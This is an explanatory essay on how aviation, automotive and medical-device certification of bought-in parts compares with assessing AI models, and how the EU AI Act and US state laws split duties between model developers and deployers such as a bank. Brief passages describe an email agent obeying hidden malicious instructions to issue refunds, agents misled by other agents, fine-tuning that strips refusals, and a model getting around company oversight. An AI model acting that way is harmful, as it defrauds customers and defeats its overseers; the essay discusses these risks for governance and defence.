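A company that builds a medical chatbot on another developer's model has to decide how far to rely on that developer's tests. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have long had the same problem with the parts they buy. Even if a part comes with test results or an official approval, someone still has to be responsible for the finished product.

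### Engines, propellers and equipment

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates. The FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines* explains that a certified engine must still meet the installation requirements for the kind of aircraft it goes into, and that the FAA office in charge of that aircraft decides whether it does. The FAA's *Propeller Installation Requirements* describes the same arrangement for propellers, except that their installation must also meet noise rules.

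The second approval covers dangers that the engine maker can't assess alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), no single failure or probable combination of failures in an engine installation may endanger the airplane, apart from extremely unlikely structural failures. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a bursting engine, whose fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The location of those lines depends on the aircraft.

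Smaller equipment can meet a Technical Standard Order (TSO), a minimum performance standard for one type of article. According to FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, a TSO authorization lets a company manufacture the article, but installing it in an aircraft requires separate approval. FAA's *Installation of TSOA Articles and LODA Appliances* (2011) says that the TSO marking does not show that an article meets the aircraft's own requirements. The installer can reuse the supplier's approved data where the two sets of requirements overlap, but must supply the rest. If the article has extra functions that the standard doesn't cover, most of the evidence for them must be evaluated at installation.

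Suppliers also change their products, and a minor change may appear only as a new software version under the same basic part number. The company that holds the aircraft's approval then has to work out whether the change affects the aircraft, and the FAA advises it to keep a list of the versions it has checked.

An engine may also depend on parts that its maker doesn't supply. A US rule, which Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, reproduces, requires the engine's installation instructions to state how those parts must connect to the engine and the reliability assumed for them in the engine's certification. If the engine's controls need electricity from the aircraft, for example, the aircraft maker can look up how reliable the supply must be.

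### How MCAS got through

Approving a whole aircraft doesn't guarantee that anyone has assessed it as a whole. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Investigators suspected that MCAS had acted on readings from a single faulty sensor, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

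The FAA then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread the safety analysis over several documents and reused parts of the previous 737's analysis without adequately checking that they still applied.

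Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. Boeing's engineers did not consider it new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker. They extended it to low speeds during flight tests.

| Version of the MCAS requirements | What it covered | Safety analysis that JATR found |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speeds only, as on the tanker | Yes |
| Revision D | Low speeds added during flight tests | None |
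| Revision E | The version on the certified aircraft | None |

Boeing thought high speeds were the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment. JATR's chairman, Hart (2019), describes the result in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

Boeing also relied on a single worst case, in which one angle sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from one sensor much more dangerous, because the reading could cause MCAS to push the nose down while also setting off other alarms that distracted the pilots. A single-sensor fault is also likely to be far more common than the combination Boeing analysed, since only one sensor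 has to go wrong.

The pilots were the main protection. Boeing assumed they would correct the aircraft after each activation, so it concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one. Such an assumption can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a false activation happens once in 100,000 flights. The aircraft then crashes once in 100 million flights if pilots fail to recover one time in 1,000, but once in a million flights if they fail one time in 10.

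JATR found that Boeing had carried over its assumptions about pilots from earlier aircraft without formally validating them, and that MCAS made those assumptions false in some conditions. Boeing recorded assumptions on sheets separate from its requirements database, so engineers could easily lose sight of them. Pilots' responses varied. Hart notes that one crew successfully handled the failure on the first aircraft the day before it crashed with a different crew.

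The rules for modified aircraft made it easier to assess MCAS in pieces. The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1967 design, and a manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft can limit its reassessment to the changed areas and whatever they affect. JATR concluded that the certification had followed this rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects, the connections between systems, or the pilots. JATR recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crews, and in proportion to that effect.

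The FAA was also poorly placed to notice the problem. It had delegated approval of safety documents on MCAS to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, and its own office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff. JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

JATR had about five months and the benefit of hindsight, and its recommendations came from individual members without any check for consensus. The wider record of certification is also very good, with airliners averaging one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the review. MCAS is therefore poor evidence against approving parts separately, but much better evidence that approving the whole achieves little if the analysis behind it considers each part separately.

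The FAA's own review lists three problems with MCAS: its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the control surface on the tail (FAA, 2022). A 2020 law changed how the agency delegates its authority (Congressional Research Service, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The FAA certified another version, the 737 MAX-7, in August 2026 and reported that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026).

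### Car parts designed for an unknown car

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve a vehicle model before it goes on sale. In the European Union, a national authority approves the whole vehicle type and can separately approve some components, such as headlamps. Much of the detailed work on electronics and software follows international standards that companies adopt voluntarily or because their customers require them.

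ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Suppliers often design a part before they know which car will use it, so the standard allows for a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about what the car will do and what it will require of the part, then designs the part to match. The carmaker has to check those assumptions against the real car. Suppose a motor supplier assumes that the car will cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault signal. If the car takes half a second, the supplier's evidence doesn't apply to that car, and someone has to change the motor, change the car or show that the delay is harmless.

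McDermid and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that carmakers could install in several arrangements: one at each wheel, one at each rear wheel, one on the rear axle, or one on the rear axle plus one at each front wheel. The same fault can have different effects in each arrangement. If a motor at a front wheel suddenly stops, the car may pull to one side, but if the motor on the rear axle stops, the car may only slow down. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one real car.

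ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur when nothing is broken. A camera system might work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. Engineers look for conditions like this and try to reduce the number they don't know about. McDermid and colleagues see tests of an AI model's capabilities as largely this kind of work. The comparison fits misuse well, because a model that gives correct instructions for a weapon hasn't malfunctioned.

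UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the whole vehicle. The manufacturer writes a safety case arguing that the vehicle is acceptably safe in the places and conditions where it will drive. The standard lists the topics the argument must address, including how the company will keep checking its claims once the vehicle is in use, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Evidence about a camera or a vision model can support the argument, but the conclusion has to be about the vehicle.

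### Medical devices and software of unknown provenance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly reviews finished medical devices. The legal definition of a device includes components, but FDA rules exempt most companies that make only components from registration and quality-system requirements. The main reason is that a component's risk depends on its intended use. A wrong reading from a pressure sensor could suffocate a patient if the sensor is in a ventilator, but not if the same sensor is in a coffee machine. The device maker has to control its suppliers and show that the finished product is safe and effective.

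A device maker may lack information that a supplier considers secret. The supplier can put this information in a confidential master file, which the FDA consults when it reviews the device. An AI developer could use a similar file to show a regulator its training data or test results without showing them to customers.

Software makes the problem more obvious, because device makers use a lot of code written for other purposes. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, calls this "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. If a failure could injure someone, the device maker must state what it needs the software to do and what the software needs in order to run. The maker must also record the exact version and check the supplier's published list of known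 faults for any that could endanger a patient.

A general-purpose language model fits this definition, but the list of faults would be hard to write. An ordinary program might have a known fault when a date is missing, which the device maker can prevent by requiring a date. A language model's mistakes can depend on small differences in wording, as they did in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. No practical list could include every wording that leads to a mistake, so the device maker has to rely more on testing the finished product.

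Updates are a problem because a changed device may need a new review. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. For AI, the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its tumour-detection software for new scanners if the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set of scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company can make those changes without another application as long as it follows the plan.

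This works best when the device maker controls the model and knows what it wants to change. If a company builds its product on a model it accesses over the internet, the model's developer may replace that model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The plan could require the company to run its full tests before switching, but it couldn't describe in advance what the new model will do differently.

A model with no medical purpose isn't a medical device, but a product that uses it to diagnose patients normally is. The company that sells the product therefore has to provide the evidence, even if it can't inspect the model. In November 2024, the FDA was still working out how to assess devices that use generative AI, and it asked an advisory committee what evidence to require before and after they go on sale.

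### A list of assumptions for an AI model

An AI model resembles a safety element out of context because its developer tests it without knowing what customers will build, much as a supplier designs a motor without knowing which car will use it. McDermid and colleagues point out the similarity between these elements and capability evaluations. A developer could publish the conditions under which its test results hold, and a company building a product with the model could check that the product meets each condition.

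| Condition in the developer's tests | What the product company checks | If the condition is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model had no tools | Can the product browse the web or run code? | Test again with those tools |
| Each attempt had 2.5 million tokens | Can the product work for longer? | Test with a larger budget |
| A classifier read every request | Do any requests bypass the developer's servers? | Redirect them or add another classifier |
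| The results are for one version of the model | Has the developer changed it? | Repeat the tests that the change could affect |

The list would show, for example, that the invented model's score without tools doesn't apply to a product with tools. With such a list, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case would also have known which system the case covered.

But a list only helps if somebody checks it. Boeing had written down its assumption about pilots, but that did not ensure that anyone checked it. A list also leaves out conditions the developer never thought of, and AI developers have much less experience of what can go wrong than engine makers.

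Some customers won't be able to repeat the tests. A carmaker can put a motor on a test stand, but a small software company probably has no experts in biological weapons and no access to a helpful-only variant. The TSO system is a useful precedent because an installer reuses approved data wherever it applies and adds evidence only for the rest. Similarly, an AI developer could test dangerous abilities with a wide range of tools and budgets, so customers would need new tests only if their products fell outside that range.

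### Where the comparison breaks down

A motor has one purpose, and even the awkward example from McDermid and colleagues had only four arrangements. A general-purpose model might have 100 uses, 20 sets of tools and 10 kinds of user, which makes 20,000 combinations. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many possible applications for its risk to be evaluated without defining where it will operate. She proposes borrowing the idea of an "operational design domain", which in automated driving describes the conditions in which a system should behave properly.

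This solves much of the problem for a narrow product. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters can list the kinds of letter, the staff who will read the summaries and the mistakes that could hurt a patient. This helps much less with a public chat product, because its developer could define a narrow domain only by forbidding most of what people pay for.

Engineers also know a lot about how a valve or a sensor fails before they build anything with it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with AI developers, who discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Developers therefore often argue that an AI is no worse than what people used before, but that alternative may never have been certified either. A chatbot whose medical advice is as good as a search engine's might still give bad advice. Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases can handle probabilities,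 human operators and gradual changes in use, so they think the old methods are useful but insufficient on their own.

Malicious users widen the gap. Khlaaf distinguishes safety (protecting the world from a system) from security (protecting a system from attackers). Both are needed when someone jailbreaks a model to plan an attack. An engineer can estimate how often a sensor will fail because its failures aren't deliberate, but an attacker keeps looking for the one prompt that works. A failure rate from ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about misuse.

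Parts also change faster in AI. According to McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers have traditionally examined the decision to put a product into use more closely than later updates. That is risky for AI because a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that depend on it. The aviation rule on software versions would help only if those companies could tell that the version had changed. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version available for a while, and a company that runs open weights avoids the problem because its copy stays the same. But repeating the analysis for a new version would still take a lot of work. McDermid and colleagues note that experts do most traditional safety analysis by hand, and they consider this impossible at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI without much more automation.

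They therefore suggest dividing the work. A safety case for a product could contain separate arguments about the general model, its adaptation to a purpose and the system around it. The regulator for each industry would judge AI in its own field. A shipping authority, for example, would assess a model that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to consider whether the same model could help someone influence an election. A national AI regulator would deal with such direct uses and advise the industry regulators. It would also watch for failures that cross industries. For example, the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries could all fail at once because they share a model, even though each transport authority might have found its own system acceptable.

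## Which assessments fall to the model's provider and which to the deployer?

Regulators can divide responsibility for AI products among themselves, but companies still have to produce the evidence. The provider that trained a model knows the model's weights, training data and safeguards, and can test a helpful-only variant. The deployer that puts the model to use knows the users, the tools, the permissions and the consequences of a mistake.

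Suppose a bank uses a model from a developer's API to build an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. The developer's tests show that the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email about once in 200 attempts. The bank's records show that criminals send it 10,000 emails a year that could carry such instructions. Together, these invented figures imply 50 wrongful refunds a year, but each company has only one of the two figures.

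Even if they shared the figures, the answer could be wrong, because the developer measured its rate with its own emails and tools, and the bank may have fine-tuned the model since. Someone has to test the agent on the bank's kind of email, and the law doesn't always specify who is responsible.

### Models and systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them.

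| Role | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The same, and also evaluate and attack the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | 2 August 2025 |
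| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it | The same dates |

Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that create these risks. A developer can contest this, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. A safeguard such as a good classifier can help the developer meet its duties, but it doesn't remove them. The EU classifies models much as OpenAI's 2025 framework does, by what they can do without counting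 safeguards.

Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before going on the market. The Commission does count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model runs a process essential to a service for customers.

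It is therefore uncertain how the Act would treat IM1, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission regards everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. The duties would therefore seem to cover IM1 if it shared its pre-training with a model on sale in the EU, but they might not if OpenAI trained it separately and never put it on the market.

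For systems, the duties depend on the intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). A provider can therefore avoid many duties by excluding those uses.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

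Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the bank bought a general office assistant and used it to score loan applicants, it would take on the provider's duties, because the Act lists assessing whether an individual can repay a loan as a high-risk use.

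The assistant's original provider would then have to help the bank. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, it would have to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A carmaker needs much the same from the supplier of a part designed without a particular car in mind. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This clause protects the provider from a use it never wanted, but a bank that ignores it has to assess the loan tool with less information.

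Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

### The one-third rule

A company that changes a model's weights can also become the provider of a new model. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the change used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

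Suppose the original model has 200 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold is 2 × 10^25. The bank fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of old correspondence. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

The bank is about 170,000 times below the threshold, so it doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model.

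If the bank doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces that figure with a legal threshold. The limit then becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. On 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, the bank's fine-tuning would take five minutes, while reaching the higher limit would take about 96 days.

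A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified version. If the model is an ordinary general-purpose one, the company's duties cover only the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The rule is easy to apply and keeps small companies from having to repeat a frontier developer's work. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. Qi and colleagues trained away most of a model's refusals with only ten examples. Adding tools requires no training, so a scaffold could quadruple the success rate of a cyberattack without making anyone a model provider under the rule.

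The Commission could answer that the criterion is a significant change and that the one-third test is only indicative. That leaves room for exceptions to the test, but a company that has removed a model's refusals is unlikely to claim that one applies to it. The Commission also says that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and that it may change its approach.

It can also be unclear who modified a model when it is fine-tuned through an API, because the customer supplies the examples while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. The developer might then remain responsible for the bank's private version as well as the original. That would make sense for testing refusals and dangerous capabilities, since the bank can't inspect the weights.

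### What the Code of Practice asks developers to test

The Act doesn't describe in detail how to evaluate a model. A voluntary code provides much of that detail, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

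The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. But it asks those providers to consider the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, and they must match the scaffolds and tools it is expected to be used with. Expected use includes any integration that the developer plans or is considering, and any that it knows customers already use with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model. For example, a developer that knows banks connect its older models to payment systems can't test a new model only as a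 chatbot unless it can rule out that use.

The Code also requires developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, and to test more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on those safeguards. In a report to the Commission's AI Office, the developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. This is close to the paired results that Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to give to governments. The developer must also explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold.

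The report goes to the AI Office, and Article 53 gives the bank only the documentation meant for companies that build on the model. To compare the report's assumptions with its own agent, the bank would have to ask for the part that states them, and a large bank is much more likely to get it than a small one.

The people who led the drafting expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models and hire many more specialists to enforce them.

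### Enforcement and the delayed dates

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, order a recall and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

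The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU product law. Cars, aircraft and trains mostly stay under their own sectoral laws.

For more than a year, the EU can fine a model's developer for a poor evaluation but can't use the high-risk rules against a company that builds a dangerous system with the model. Other laws, such as those on banking and data protection, still apply. Mayer Brown reports that the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new date. A bank that launches a loan tool in 2026 and doesn't change its design could be exempt from them for years. Whether replacing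 the hosted model inside the tool counts as a significant change could matter a great deal, since the model's developer may replace it without asking the bank.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

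SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must regularly send California's emergency office a summary of its assessments of those risks. A model like IM1 could therefore fall under SB 53 without ever going on sale, if its training used enough compute, though the EU's law is less clear on this point.

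New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 also appears aimed mainly at frontier developers.

California and New York both regulate the developer. Model size helps determine which companies each law covers, but neither law sets a capability level at which a model becomes illegal. Neither law specifies how a bank must test an agent it deploys. The bank's duties come from other laws, such as those on lending and consumer protection.

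As of autumn 2026, the United States had no comparable federal statute. The government's most forceful action against a model that year was a June order that relied on export law and led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a December 2025 executive order, the president directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but a successful lawsuit could block one.

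The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU, covers the four risk areas that the EU Code requires every signatory to consider: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has no separate category for manipulation, so the legal document seems to extend the company's commitments there. OpenAI says the voluntary framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires, so readers need both documents to know what the company has promised.

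### Who assesses the bank's agent?

Suppose the bank's email agent works well, and the bank extends it to recommend whether to approve personal loans. The bank built the system and uses it, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. Under the EU's rules, once they all apply, the work divides roughly like this:

| Question | Who has to answer it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help with a weapon or a major cyberattack? | The model's developer | It can't foresee every tool that customers will add |
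| Do the developer's classifiers withstand attack? | The model's developer | Customers' software may change what the classifiers see |
| Did fine-tuning weaken the refusals? | The bank for its own product; perhaps the developer too | The bank can't inspect the weights |
| Can a hidden instruction trigger a refund? | The bank, through its general duty to control its own payments | It doesn't know the model's failure rate |
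| Are the loan recommendations accurate and fair? | The bank, as provider of a high-risk system | It needs information from the developer |
| Do loan officers check the recommendations? | The bank, as deployer | Staff may stop checking once the agent is usually right |

The bank might avoid some of this work by giving the agent a smaller role. Under the draft guidance, an agent that only points a loan officer to the relevant documents could count as doing a preparatory task. An agent that specifically recommends refusing the loan would not qualify, because its recommendation plays a decisive part in the decision.

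CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. The bank's agent could use a model from one company, a scaffold from another and a fraud database from a third. Each supplier may have tested its own part, but several risks arise only when the parts are combined.

One problem comes from updates. The developer might release a version that is better at following instructions, including hidden ones. Its average safety score could improve while the bank's wrongful refunds double. The developer can't see the refunds, and the bank may not know that the model has changed. Article 25 will require a written agreement for the loan tool, which could cover updates. But the email agent on its own probably isn't high-risk, so it doesn't require an agreement.

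Agents from different companies can also affect each other. A supplier's agent might send the bank an invoice with a correction to the account number, and the bank's agent might accept the correction because the message comes from a trusted address. Both agents could have passed every test their owners ran. The EU Code lists interaction with other AI systems as a source of risk, but the model's developer can't test every pair of agents that will interact, and neither owner has a clear duty to test the other's agent.

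A third risk affects the whole banking system. Suppose 20 banks use agents built on the same model, and each agent has a 1% chance on any day of wrongly freezing many accounts. If the failures are independent, all 20 agents will practically never fail on the same day. If the failures come from a shared flaw, all 20 could fail together about once every 100 days. Each bank's assessment would give the same 1% in both cases. A financial regulator could discover the shared dependence by asking every bank which model it uses, but would need the developer's help to find the flaw.

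### Where should the duty fall?

One argument for placing duties on the developer is cost. If 5,000 companies build on one model, the developer can run a good $1 million test for weapons capability once, whereas even a $50,000 test would cost $250 million in total if every company had to repeat it. Most of those companies couldn't run such a test anyway. The developer is also the only one who can retrain the original model, and during training there may be no deployer, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

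But a developer doesn't know most of the settings in which its customers use the model, and heavy liability could encourage it to forbid use in whole fields instead of learning about them. A hospital might lose a useful tool because banning medical use costs the developer less than assessing it. Duties on the developer also achieve little once someone has downloaded open weights and changed them.

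Making the deployer responsible for assessment follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context. The bank decides whether its agent can move money, and it can require a person's approval without retraining the model. It also profits from the agent, so it has a reason to weigh the benefits against the risks. This arrangement works well for mistakes in lending or refunds but very badly for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who deploys a model to attack a hospital won't carry out an impact assessment. A small company may also have no way to discover that its supplier's model is dangerous.

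In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested a more flexible principle, which is to put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose the 50 wrongful refunds in the bank example cost €200 each, or €10,000 a year. Requiring approval for unusual refunds costs the bank €2,000 and prevents 90% of the loss. Halving the model's failure rate would cost the developer €1 million, so for one bank the approval rule is the better choice.

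The answer changes if 10,000 customers have the same problem and lose a total of €100 million a year. Approval rules would cost them €20 million and reduce their losses to €10 million. Retraining would then cost €1 million and reduce losses by another €5 million. Both measures are worth taking, so a rule that selects only the cheapest party would miss one of them. Each company might also wait for the other to act, and a regulator would have to know all these costs to choose correctly.

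The principle also relies on someone being able to pay for the harm. A bank can refund its customers, but no AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. For harms of that size, a specific duty to test before release makes more sense than a lawsuit afterwards, and only the developer can carry out that duty. For ordinary harms in a known setting, the deployer can usually do more than the developer.

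Some laws already hold both the provider and the deployer responsible for the same harm. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system intended to make such material or one without reasonable safeguards against it, and a deployer breaks it by using a system to make such material. Neither can defend itself by blaming the other. This kind of rule is easier to write for a single, clearly defined harm than for everything a bank's agent might do. For the agent, a more practical rule would require one company to test the assembled system after every significant change, and require its suppliers to tell it when they make one. The bank is the natural choice because it is the only company that knows all the parts.
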